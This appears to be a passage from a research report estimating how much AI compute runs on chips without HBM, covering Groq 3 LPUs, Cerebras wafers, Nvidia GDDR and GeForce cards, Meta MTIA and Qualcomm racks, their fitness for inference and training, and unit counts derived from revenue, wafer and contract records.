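This puts the cache in HBM, which has room for it, and leaves the LPUs with weights that every user shares. Those weights still need a lot of SRAM. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that about 98% of DeepSeek R1's parameters are in feed-forward layers, which means about 658 GB at 8 bits, or more than five LPX racks hold.

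The third method is speculative decoding, which runs the small draft model on LPX and the large model on the GPUs. Each machine keeps its own cache, and only the draft tokens cross the link. A draft model needs little memory, so this is probably the cheapest way to add LPX to a system that already runs on GPUs.

Cerebras has a similar arrangement with Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services agreed to install WSE-3 systems in its data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026). Amazon's own Trainium chips, which use HBM, will run prefill and the wafers will run decode. The cache from prefill enters the wafer at 150 GB/s. For LLaMA-3 70B at 8 bits, the cache for 100,000 tokens is 16 GB, so moving it takes about 0.11 seconds, which is acceptable once per request. Storing it on the wafer is a bigger problem, since one such user takes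 up more than a third of the wafer's SRAM.

### Do these chips replace HBM chips or need them?

If each HBM-free chip has to be paired with a chip that uses HBM, a shortage of HBM also limits how useful the HBM-free chips can be. Nvidia's plans suggest this kind of pairing, since it presents Vera Rubin as the platform for both training and inference, and LPX as an extension that generates tokens faster. Groq is adding Vera Rubin racks along with LPX to its cloud service, which had depended on SRAM chips. Cerebras's stock-market filing likewise describes a future product that would handle decode while other companies' chips handle prefill.

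But many HBM-free chips can run models without help from HBM chips. Cerebras has served whole models since long before its agreement with Amazon, including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model from OpenAI. OpenAI's order for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity suggests that a large customer finds the company's wafers useful at scale. GDDR and LPDDR cards also run small and medium-sized models on their own, which reduces the number of requests that HBM chips have to serve.

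Pairing GPUs with an LPX rack can also save HBM. Once the rack holds the feed-forward weights, the GPUs no longer have to read them at every step and can use the freed memory for more users' caches. The pair still depends on HBM but may need less of it per token. The saving depends on utilisation, which nobody outside the companies can yet check. Jon Peddie Research thinks mixed systems might become standard for agents, but considers deployment costs and the range of supported models the bigger test.

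How much LPX racks add to total compute depends on how many are installed per GPU rack. Xie and colleagues list a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops at 4 bits. If its 8-bit speed is half that, a Vera Rubin rack of 72 GPUs has about 640 H100e, four times as many as an LPX rack. Adding one LPX rack to each Vera Rubin rack would then raise peak compute by only a quarter. If a trillion-parameter model needs eight LPX racks, they could have more compute than the GPU racks they work with, unless many GPU racks share the same eight.

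### Training on GDDR cards

Training needs far more memory per parameter than inference. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, commonly takes 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights, 2 for gradients, 4 for a more precise copy of the weights and 8 for two running averages. At these 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB before counting activations. Holding this takes 12 RTX PRO 6000 cards or 4 B300s, so memory capacity alone doesn't rule out training on GDDR.

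The links between cards are a bigger obstacle. Suppose each card stores a slice of the weights and optimiser data and trains on its own share of the text. In every step it must collect the full 16-bit weights twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and pass on gradients of the same size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, these transfers total 420 GB and take 6.6 seconds over PCIe 5.0 at 64 GB/s in each direction. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, the card processes about 460 tokens per second, so it must process around 3,000 tokens per step to avoid waiting for data.

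This limits the size of a cluster, because a model learns less per token once the batch grows beyond some size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 4 to 16 million tokens. Batches in that range would keep roughly 1,300 to 5,300 of these cards busy, or 650 to 2,600 H100e. A developer could use more cards by giving different layers to different cards, which reduces traffic but leaves some cards idle part of the time. Slower links between servers would also reduce the speed of a real cluster.

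GPUs with NVLink have a milder form of the same problem. They can split each layer within a server or rack, so each GPU fetches less data over the slower network outside. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that in the 2026 round, 8,192 Blackwell GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) to the test's quality target in 2.02 minutes. Those GPUs amount to more than 18,000 H100e.

### Training on Cerebras wafers

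A wafer avoids much of this communication because each layer runs on a single processor. In weight streaming, Cerebras sends the model to the wafer layer by layer from an external memory system, which holds the weights and the optimiser data. After the forward pass, the wafer receives the layers again in reverse order and sends out gradients, which the memory system uses to update the weights. The memory system doesn't need HBM.

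The slow external link limits how many wafers a batch can keep busy. Moving 420 GB at 150 GB/s takes 2.8 seconds, in which a WSE-3 at 40% of its dense speed could process about 42,000 tokens. Batches of 4 to 16 million tokens would therefore keep about 100 to 385 wafers busy, or about 750 to 3,000 H100e, which is very close to the range for the GDDR cards. The CS-4 doubles both speed and external bandwidth, so each wafer would still need the same number of tokens, but the cluster's compute would double.

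Cerebras has trained models on its own chips. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) mentions Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models from 2023. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and Cerebras trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter. This took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, well over 10,000 times less than the largest training runs of 2025. Cerebras still sells a training service, although its largest contract, with OpenAI, is for inference.

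LPUs are a poor fit for pretraining. The 70-billion-parameter model's weights, gradients and optimiser data would fill the memory of more than 2,200 LPUs, and Nvidia sells LPX only for inference.

### Reinforcement learning and the question of frontier training

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training reasoning models, and much of it is inference. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It accounts for a much larger share of the machine time because decode uses chips inefficiently. If generation runs at a tenth of the training system's utilisation, it takes up 77% of the chip-hours.

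HBM-free chips could do this part. The training system would have to send them new weights regularly, but 70 GB takes only half a second to reach a wafer and a little over a second to reach a card over PCIe 5.0. Taalas's chips would not work, since their weights are fixed in the wiring. SRAM chips might be especially useful for long attempts, because the training system otherwise has to wait for the slowest answer.

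The same model can give different results on different chips, because the chips add numbers in different orders and the rounding errors build up through the layers. Ríos and colleagues cite studies in which changes in the inference set-up, including the hardware, altered a model's accuracy by up to 9%. In reinforcement learning, these differences can distort the updates, because the training system treats the attempts as if its own copy of the model had written them. Developers can correct for small mismatches, and they already face some when they use different software on the same GPUs.

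Whether HBM-free chips count as frontier training compute depends partly on what counts as training. The argument for including them is that generation is an essential part of reinforcement learning, and that Cerebras has shown its wafers can also pretrain models. HBM-free chips that only run inference also free HBM chips for training. For example, a company that moves its customers' requests from H100s to RTX cards can use those H100s to train its next model.

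However, no leading model is publicly known to have been pretrained on such chips, and the calculations above suggest that clusters would stop scaling well at a few thousand H100e. Public information about training hardware is limited. Ríos and colleagues searched the documentation of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded open models for evidence of the hardware used to train them. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models and no usable information for more than 40%. Many of the signs, such as a mention of Nvidia's CUDA software, would be the same whether a model was trained on an RTX card or an H100.

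The case against counting HBM-free chips as training compute is weak for reinforcement learning. It is stronger for pretraining, which slow links between chips hinder most and for which developers have strong reason to use their best HBM chips. An estimate of how quickly a developer could pretrain a frontier model can omit HBM-free chips with little error, but an estimate of the developer's total training capacity should include those that can generate reinforcement learning attempts with the model in question. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, this includes only chips in groups large enough to hold the model, which takes at least 11 RTX cards, 23 wafers or eight LPX racks.

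## Sales, wafer and deployment records: how many of these chips exist

Makers of HBM-free chips rarely publish how many they have sold, so chip counts have to be calculated, mostly from company accounts, press reports about factories, and contracts measured in megawatts. These records also cover different stages of production and deployment. A wafer that enters a factory in August may not be part of a working system until the next year, and a contract for computing capacity can take several years to fill.

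### Groq 3: from wafers to racks

The best record for the Groq 3 LPU is a DIGITIMES article, *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* (Wang, 2026). It puts input at about 10,000 wafers a month on Samsung's 4 nm process, and projects more than 15,000 in 2027. These figures are estimates from August and don't come from Nvidia's or Samsung's accounts. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that they count wafers for Groq 3 alone.

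About 60 dies of 858 mm² fit on one wafer. Samsung's yield for this chip isn't public, although Wang mentions reports that it is improving. The defect density behind Epoch AI's 60% yield for Blackwell would give 58% for a die this large, so 60% is a reasonable middle value. The sum is then

10,000 wafers × 12 months × 60 dies × 60% = 4.3 million LPUs per year

Each LPX rack needs 256 of them. The table shows how much the result depends on yield.

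| Wafers per month | 40% yield | 60% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (August 2026) | 2.9 million LPUs, 11,000 racks | 4.3 million LPUs, 17,000 racks | 5.8 million LPUs, 22,500 racks |
| 15,000 (expected in 2027) | 4.3 million LPUs, 17,000 racks | 6.5 million LPUs, 25,000 racks | 8.6 million LPUs, 34,000 racks |

These numbers are surprisingly large. Xie and colleagues' figure of about fifty LPUs for $1 million implies a price of $20,000 each, so 4.3 million would bring Nvidia $86 billion a year. Nvidia's whole data-centre business reported revenue of $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, or about $205 billion at an annual rate. LPX revenue would have to reach about 40% of that within a year or so of launch. Large customers may pay much less than $20,000 per LPU, Nvidia may be building up stock, and the wafer estimate may be too high.

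The figure of 17,000 LPX racks looks less odd when compared with the number of GPU racks. The 2025 supply of CoWoS could have supported 7.2 million B200s, which would fill 100,000 racks of 72, or about six for every LPX rack. Nvidia wants customers to install LPX next to its GPU racks, so a ratio of that size is at least possible.

The number of wafers entering the factory is a poor guide to the number of racks in use, because a wafer on a process like this usually spends about three months in the factory, and packaging, testing and rack assembly take another month or two. Racks delivered by early December 2026 therefore came from wafers that Samsung started by about July, when production was still growing. If monthly input rose steadily from zero in March to 10,000 wafers in August, Samsung would have started about 20,000 wafers from April to July, enough for 480,000 to 960,000 LPUs, or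 1,900 to 3,750 racks. The real number could be much lower if production started later or Nvidia has kept some of the chips.

Public information about customers doesn't narrow down the number of chips much. The cloud company Nebius was the first customer Nvidia named, according to 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* ("Nvidia begins mass production of Samsung-made inference chip Groq 3, with Nebius the first customer"). Nvidia did not disclose the order's size or delivery dates. Groq's own cloud service is also installing LPX racks. The same article reports that Samsung makes all the LPUs, so the wafer estimate should not be missing output from another manufacturer.

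In 2024, Groq planned to deploy about 108,000 of its older 14 nm chips by early 2025. Even if Groq met that target, the total would equal only about nine days of LPU production at the rate in the table's middle column.

### Cerebras wafers sold to customers

Cerebras has been listed since May 2026, and its accounts are the most detailed financial record for any HBM-free chip. Its revenue was $24.6 million in 2022, $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $358.4 million came from hardware and the other $151.6 million from cloud and other services.

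Cerebras usually records all the revenue from a hardware sale when it ships the system or the customer accepts it. For systems in its own cloud, it records revenue over the years that customers rent them. Hardware revenue therefore gives a fairly direct count of wafers sold, but the wafers in Cerebras's cloud need a separate calculation.

Warrants complicate the revenue figures for 2026. Cerebras has given some large customers the right to buy its shares for almost nothing, and accounting rules require it to deduct the value of these warrants from revenue in stages, even though the customers still pay the full invoice. Cerebras also publishes "core" revenue, which is better for counting chips because it adds the deductions back and leaves out data-centre costs passed on to customers. Cerebras (2026) reported second-quarter hardware revenue of $54.1 million under normal accounting rules and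 $82.1 million on the core measure, so using the official figure would understate the number of wafers sold by a third.

Cerebras's core hardware revenue was $193.7 million in the first half of 2026 and $86 million in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of about $280 million. The third-quarter figure comes from 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese business news service.

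Xie and colleagues put the price of one wafer, with the system around it, at about $1 million. As a rough check, Cerebras's accounts show that the hardware it sold in 2025 cost $204.7 million to provide. At Xie and colleagues' estimate of $450,000 in parts per system, that would cover at most 455 systems, for an average price of at least $790,000. Memory was cheaper in 2025, so the maximum number of systems could be somewhat higher. But the cost figure also includes staff, shipping and warranty repairs, which would mean fewer systems at a higher price. The table uses $0.8 million to $1.5 million per wafer.

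| Period | Hardware revenue | Wafers at $1.5 million | Wafers at $0.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $212 million | 140 | 265 |
| 2025 | $358 million | 240 | 450 |
| January to September 2026 (core) | $280 million | 185 | 350 |
| Total | $850 million | 570 | 1,060 |

Sales before 2024 would probably add fewer than a hundred, mostly of an older wafer.

Most of these wafers went to two organisations in Abu Dhabi. The technology group G42 provided 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025, when Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence provided another 62%. Customers can install their machines in other countries, so these figures don't show where the systems are.

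Converting a count of Cerebras systems or racks to wafers requires knowing the model. A CS-3 contains one wafer and a CS-4 contains three. According to SemiAnalysis, a CS-3 rack holds two wafers and a CS-4 rack holds three. Cerebras planned to ship the first CS-4s in the third quarter of 2026, so later system counts may mix the two models.

### Wafers in Cerebras's own cloud

Hardware sales are no longer the main part of Cerebras's business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that hardware revenue under standard accounting rules fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million. Cerebras was keeping more of its wafers, so the fall in hardware sales does not show that it made fewer.

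Cerebras's spending on property and equipment gives one estimate of how many wafers it has kept for its own use. It spent $23.4 million in 2024, $382.7 million in 2025 and $548.9 million in the first half of 2026. According to the prospectus, the 2025 spending was mainly for systems to run the cloud service. If 60% to 90% of the $955 million total went into systems at $450,000 each, Cerebras had built systems containing 1,300 to 1,900 wafers for itself by the end of June 2026.

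Cloud revenue gives another estimate. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, described below, is worth more than $20 billion for 750 MW over three or four years, or about $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year. Cerebras's core revenue from cloud and other services was about $145 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $580 million at an annual rate. If other customers pay similar prices, this revenue would correspond to 65 to 87 MW. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kW, or 32.5 kW with a 30% allowance for cooling and supporting equipment, so this capacity would power 2,000 to 3,500 wafers.

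That is probably too high, because "other services" includes custom model work and support contracts for systems that customers already own. Removing $35 million a quarter for these, slightly more than the whole category earned in early 2025, lowers the range to about 1,500 to 2,600. The revenue and equipment estimates then agree reasonably well, given that the equipment estimate stops in June and Cerebras was adding systems quickly. They also have different weaknesses, since spending on buildings would distort the equipment estimate and the revenue estimate would be off if other customers paid more or less than OpenAI.

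Together with the wafers sold, this suggests that Cerebras had between 2,000 and 4,500 wafers in use or ready for use in September 2026. Some may be counted twice, because the company's accounts mention rented equipment, which may include systems it sold earlier. Even the upper figure is less than half the number of wafers that Samsung reportedly starts for Groq 3 in one month. By this measure, which counts only silicon, the Groq programme would be much larger if Wang's estimate is right.

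### The OpenAI contract in wafers

In December 2025, OpenAI made a binding agreement to buy 750 MW of inference capacity from Cerebras. Cerebras is to install it in stages from 2026 to 2028, and each stage has a term of three or four years, which OpenAI can extend to five. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 GW by the end of 2030 and has lent Cerebras about $1 billion to expand production and data centres.

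The number of wafers per megawatt depends on which system Cerebras installs and on whether the contracted power covers only the computers or the whole building, including cooling. The table uses 25 kW per wafer for the CS-3 and 43 kW for the CS-4, with and without an extra 30% for cooling and other building loads.

| System | Power per wafer | Wafers in 750 MW | Contract value per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
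| CS-3, computers only | 25 kW | 30,000 | $0.67 million |
| CS-3, with 30% extra | 32.5 kW | 23,000 | $0.87 million |
| CS-4, computers only | 43 kW | 17,000 | $1.2 million |
| CS-4, with 30% extra | 56 kW | 13,000 | $1.5 million |

The contract's value gives a separate estimate. Cerebras's core gross margin was 41% in the second quarter of 2026, so direct costs took 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. If the margin stays the same and the parts for a system cost $450,000, Cerebras has to earn at least $760,000 per wafer over the contract, and $20 billion could pay for at most 26,000 wafers. If Cerebras instead charges 1.5 times a wafer's sale price, to cover several years of operation, it would earn $1.5 million per wafer and the contract would cover about 13,000 wafers.

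The ranges estimated from power and from revenue overlap almost completely, but both are wide, so the overlap is only weak confirmation, though it does make the extremes less likely. At 30,000 wafers, OpenAI would be renting each one for several years for about two-thirds of its purchase price. A fleet made up mostly of CS-4s, whose first shipments were due just as the large installations began, would put the total nearer 13,000 to 17,000. Later wafers may draw even more power, so the same contracted megawatts could cover fewer of them.

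The option would add 22,000 to 50,000 wafers on the same assumptions. OpenAI has a financial reason to exercise it, because some of its warrants for Cerebras shares depend on buying the full 2 GW. A count of existing or contracted chips should still exclude these wafers, because the option does not commit OpenAI to buying them.

Very little of the contracted capacity could have been running by September 2026. The 65 to 87 MW estimated above covers all of Cerebras's cloud customers, and is only about a tenth of the 750 MW that OpenAI contracted for.

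### Microsoft and the rest of the backlog

Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026, including $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter. At the end of September, it had $26.1 billion in remaining performance obligations (signed contracts it had yet to fulfil), mostly from its contract with OpenAI.

In November Cerebras announced a deal with Microsoft. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that Cerebras gave few details and expects the first revenue from the deal in early 2027. Cerebras's backlog rose from $25.4 billion to $26.1 billion in three months, and Wheatley thinks this small rise does little to answer concerns that the company's newer deals are small.

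The $26.1 billion backlog probably excludes the Microsoft deal. It covers contracts signed by the end of the quarter on 30 September, and Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, said on 12 November that the companies had signed about a month earlier. Cerebras recognised about $0.2 billion of revenue in the third quarter and the backlog still rose by $0.7 billion, so other new contracts must have added about $0.9 billion. At OpenAI's price, this would buy 34 MW, or roughly 600 to 1,400 wafers. That is far below the OpenAI order but large compared with everything Cerebras had installed by then.

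Oracle plans to offer Cerebras inference through its cloud in 2027, and Cerebras's arrangement with Amazon is due to reach customers in the first quarter of that year. The sizes of these deployments aren't known, so treating every partnership as a large order would overstate how many wafers will be deployed.

### What holds Cerebras back

Cerebras says its main difficulty is finding places to put its systems. In its prospectus, it calls expanding data-centre capacity a key determinant of growth and explains that it needs long leases covering both space and power. A bank credit line it arranged in April could at first be used only for guarantees to data-centre landlords and developers. Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that the shortage of data-centre space was hurting profits by June. The company's shares fell 10% even though revenue had nearly doubled.

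By August, Cerebras had more than 600 MW of data-centre capacity in operation or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and by November it had 700 MW. These totals include buildings that may still be empty or unfinished, and counting them as installed hardware would add more than 10,000 wafers that don't yet exist.

Cerebras presents chip supply as an advantage, saying that it has secured the TSMC wafers it needs and uses no HBM, CoWoS or 3 nm production, all of which are scarce. It has added assembly lines at three contract manufacturers and plans to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. The estimates above imply that it built roughly 750 to 1,200 wafers into systems in 2025, so a tenfold increase would bring the rate to 7,500 to 12,000 a year. At the upper rate, Cerebras could build all the hardware for OpenAI's contract in one to two and a half years.

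Cerebras is selling shares, so it has an interest in assuring investors that its supply is secure. In its prospectus, which is more cautious than its August results, it says that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from suppliers and depends on single companies for some parts. But it needs relatively few wafers. Even 12,000 a year is 1,000 a month, a tenth of the reported input for Groq 3. Cerebras also had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so money was not the immediate constraint. The evidence fits its claim that the constraints were buildings and power.

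### Nvidia's GDDR cards for data centres

The number of L40S and RTX PRO Server cards is much harder to estimate. Nvidia's quarterly accounts put all products made for data centres in one Data Center category, so sales of these cards are combined with the much larger sales of Hopper and Blackwell. Nvidia has traditionally counted workstation versions of the RTX PRO 6000 under professional graphics and GeForce cards under gaming, so three cards with the same GB202 die could appear in three different categories.

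The most specific figure is one analyst's forecast, mentioned by Epoch AI, that Nvidia would sell $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 cards in 2023. At the $7,000 to $10,000 that resellers have typically charged for the L40S, that would be 200,000 to 430,000 cards. Epoch AI's own chip counts round L40 sales down to zero. The analyst made the forecast during a severe H100 shortage, and nothing in Nvidia's accounts confirms that the sales happened.

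Nvidia's total revenue helps set a range for the longer period. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products, without networking, as $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. The 2023 forecast would have been 5% to 8% of that year's amount. The percentage probably fell afterwards, because sales of HBM chips grew so quickly. If GDDR cards made up between 1% and 5% of the $252 billion total, they brought in $2.5 billion to $12.6 billion. The number of cards would be

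- at least: $2.5 billion ÷ $10,000 = 250,000
- at most: $12.6 billion ÷ $7,000 = 1.8 million

The percentages are assumptions. The forecast suggests that 5% is possible, and a figure far below 1% is unlikely because large cloud companies rent out these cards, including Amazon (the L40S) and Google (the RTX PRO 6000). Nvidia also receives less per card than a reseller charges, so a given revenue would imply more cards than reseller prices suggest. The range covers only cards worth several thousand dollars each. It leaves out Nvidia's smaller data-centre cards with GDDR6, such as the L4 and the older T4, which would add many units but less compute per unit.

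The RTX PRO servers came on sale in 2025, so most of their sales fall after the period covered. They could have changed the total considerably in 2026, particularly if customers who couldn't get Blackwell chips bought them instead. Nvidia also designed a version for China, the RTX PRO 6000D. Some analysts expected production of more than a million in the second half of 2025, but that September Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying it, so the production forecast shouldn't be counted as sales.

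### GeForce cards used for AI

Nvidia sells far more GeForce GPUs than data-centre chips of any kind. In the quarter to October 2025, its revenue outside data centres was $5.8 billion, which included gaming, workstations and cars. At an average of $300 to $500 per GPU, that would be at most 12 million to 19 million GPUs. Nvidia therefore sells tens of millions of GeForce GPUs a year, most of them cheap cards and laptop chips with too little memory for large models.

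Research papers show that people use the better gaming cards, such as the GeForce RTX 4090, for AI. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers mention each kind of chip. Based on papers published by 1 June, it projects 6,557 mentions of the RTX 4090 in 2026, up 9% from the year before. That is 13% of all the chip mentions it tracks and two-thirds as many as the H100 and H200 have together. Groq's chips have 264 mentions and Cerebras's have 242. Some of those papers have authors who work for the chip companies.

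The index counts mentions rather than compute, so a student who fine-tunes a small model on one RTX 4090 adds as much to the count as a laboratory that trains on a thousand H100s. Academic researchers also publish much more about their hardware than companies do. The index is good evidence that GeForce cards are common in AI research, but it can't show how many of them run AI models for most of the day.

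If Nvidia sells 50 million GeForce GPUs a year and 1% are high-end cards used mainly for AI, that is 500,000 cards a year, more than the 2023 forecast for the L40. If the share is 0.1%, it is 50,000. Neither sales records nor citation counts can show which share is closer to the truth, so any total should list GeForce cards separately.

### Meta's MTIA chips

In early 2026 Meta said that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which taken literally could mean anything from 200,000 to just under a million. The statement is unusually good evidence of scale because it comes from the chips' owner and describes chips in use instead of orders or wafers.

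Only the two early MTIA generations count here, because they use LPDDR, while the MTIA 300 and its successors use HBM. The early generations had been in service since 2023 and 2024, and the MTIA 300 had only recently entered production when Meta made the statement, so most of the deployed chips probably had no HBM. If at most a quarter used HBM, there were between 150,000 and 900,000 LPDDR chips.

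That total should grow slowly, if at all, as Meta turns to the newer designs. If Meta later says it has a million MTIA chips, that would not mean it had added many HBM-free ones.

The number is also less impressive than it sounds, because a second-generation MTIA chip draws only 90 W, and 900,000 of them would use 81 MW. Cerebras's cloud used a similar amount of power in September 2026 with a few thousand wafers.

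### Qualcomm's planned racks

Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, is the main announced customer for Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250. When Qualcomm presented these chips in October 2025, Humain aimed to install 200 MW of them, starting in 2026. Qualcomm said one rack uses 160 kW, so 200 MW would be 1,250 racks, or about 960 if the 200 MW also covers cooling and other equipment that add 30% to the racks' power use.

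Assuming 50 to 100 cards per rack, Humain's plan would come to between 48,000 and 125,000 cards. This is a target and doesn't show how many cards Qualcomm has delivered. The AI250 isn't due until 2027, so a large part of the 200 MW was never likely to be in place by the end of 2026.

Qualcomm has sold its earlier Cloud AI 100 cards for years, and cloud providers have offered them, but sales have been too small to appear separately in its results. Intel planned to send out only samples of Crescent Island in the second half of 2026. Tenstorrent, d-Matrix and Taalas are private companies, and their volumes are probably small compared with those of Nvidia or Meta.

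### Chinese cards without HBM

Chinese companies sell many inference cards with LPDDR or GDDR, including Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo and Moore Threads's MTT S4000. Estimates of China's chip output usually focus on Huawei's larger Ascend processors, which use HBM. Epoch AI's sales data, for example, combine outside analysts' volume estimates for Huawei's flagship chips, so the totals probably don't include small inference cards.

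Even a company's own unit count may not show how many of its chips lack HBM. The 2025 annual report of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, gives the number of units it produced and sold, and Epoch AI bases its revenue-based estimate of Cambricon's sales on that report. But Cambricon has sold both LPDDR cards, such as the MLU370, and larger chips with HBM, and the reported totals combine all its product lines. Separating the two would require sales by model.

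Any range for the number of Chinese HBM-free cards would be little more than a guess. The number may well be significant, because Chinese companies can buy LPDDR and GDDR much more easily than HBM. Customs records don't help much, since a memory chip for an inference card looks the same as one for a phone or a games console.

### The counts compared

The units in this table range from a 90 W chip to a wafer drawing more than 40 kW, so adding up the counts would be meaningless. Confidence refers to the number of units, not to whether the underlying record is genuine.

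| Product | Units | Date or period | Type of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU, production rate | 2.9–5.8 million per year | August 2026 | Press estimate of wafers, assumed yield | Low to medium |
| Groq 3 LPU, in delivered racks | Up to about 1 million, possibly far fewer | Early December 2026 | Calculation from the same estimate | Very low |
| First Groq LPU | About 108,000 planned | Early 2025 | Company target | Low |
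| Cerebras wafers sold | 570–1,060 | January 2024 to September 2026 | Company accounts, estimated price | Medium |
| Cerebras wafers in its own cloud | 1,500–3,500 | September 2026 | Company accounts, estimated costs and rental prices | Low to medium |
| Cerebras wafers due to OpenAI | 13,000–30,000 | 2026 to 2028 | Contract described in a company filing | Medium |
| Nvidia GDDR data-centre cards | 0.25–1.8 million | February 2023 to October 2025 | Company revenue, assumed percentage and price | Low |
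| GeForce GPUs, all uses | Tens of millions per year | 2025 | Company revenue, assumed price | Medium |
| GeForce GPUs mainly used for AI | Perhaps 50,000–500,000 per year | 2025 | Illustrative percentages | Very low |
| Meta MTIA with LPDDR | 150,000–900,000 | Early 2026 | Company statement | Medium |
| Qualcomm AI200 and AI250 for Humain | 48,000–125,000 planned | From 2026 | Company target, assumed cards per rack | Low |
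| Chinese cards without HBM | No usable estimate | – | – | – |

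## Estimates of the share of AI compute outside the memory and packaging limits

Converting each product to H100e makes the counts in the last section comparable, but calculating a share also requires a world total. The best public total comes from Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, which covers the flagship AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. By the end of 2025 these companies had sold about 20 million H100e, more than 10 million of them during 2025.

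### What the world total measures

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, so some of the 20 million weren't yet running. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others. They don't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while sales grow this fast.

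Older, lower figures for the total still circulate. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave it as more than 15 million. Sales had reached about 16 million by the third quarter of 2025, so one more quarter of data could explain most of the increase.

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for both inference and training. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. The Cerebras WSE-3 has the same dense speed at 8 and 16 bits, so the choice between them doesn't affect its figure.

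For most of the dataset's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The difference was about 0.7 million H100e, roughly twice the central estimate below for all HBM-free chips worldwide combined.

### The judgement that untracked chips are under 10%

Epoch AI believes that the AI chip families missing from its dataset together likely account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this estimate partly on research into individual companies, which it describes as mostly limited and shallow, and partly on industry estimates and analysis of inputs such as HBM and CoWoS. It also thinks it would have heard more about any other company that had reached the scale of AMD or Trainium.

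The four designers in Epoch AI's components study used most of the 2025 supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging, which left little for other chips that need them, such as Microsoft's Maia or Intel's Gaudi. An analysis of HBM and CoWoS supply can't put an upper bound on the number of chips made without HBM.

The argument that a large company would be hard to miss works better for HBM-free start-ups, but only above a certain size. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provide about 0.9 million H100e of compute, or 4% to 5% of the world total. A start-up could have a third as much without attracting the same attention. The argument doesn't work at all for GDDR cards, because Nvidia sells most of them.

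The outside share could exceed 10%, because the chips missing from the dataset only partly overlap with those that use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Many of the untracked chips use HBM, including Intel's Gaudi 3. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of these in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, though Epoch AI doubts that it did. Nvidia's GDDR cards don't use HBM, but they come from a company that the dataset tracks.

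### How the dataset counts Nvidia's GDDR cards

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by splitting its data-centre computing revenue among chip models and dividing each share by the chip's price. It rounds L40 sales down to zero for lack of information but keeps the revenue from those cards in the total. The estimate therefore counts that revenue as H100 sales and overstates the number of H100s Nvidia made.

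Counting L40S revenue as H100s slightly understates the cards' compute. At $7,000 to $10,000 each, L40S cards cost $19,000 to $27,000 per H100e, while Epoch AI's average price for an H100 is between $26,000 and $31,000, depending on the year. The plain L40 has only about half the L40S's 8-bit speed at a broadly similar price, so counting its revenue as H100s overstates its compute.

A revenue-based count therefore includes roughly the right amount of compute but attributes it to the wrong chips, while a count based on HBM or CoWoS leaves the cards out. Subtracting the second count from the first would in principle give the cards' compute, but both totals are uncertain by far more than a few percent.

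Nvidia's disclosures give a weak check on how much GDDR revenue there could be. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, slightly below Huang's total. If the revenue used in the model included many billions of dollars of GDDR sales, the model should overestimate the number of GPUs. But Epoch AI raised its H100 prices partly to fit Huang's statement, and an inflated price would hide the overestimate.

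The revenue figures allow for a larger share. Epoch AI's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion, whereas Huang put it at $100 billion. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that L40 cards account for close to $20 billion of the gap, and suggests rounding, server parts and software as other explanations. The last section's upper assumption for all GDDR data-centre cards, $12.6 billion, would explain about half of the gap. That figure is possible but probably too high.

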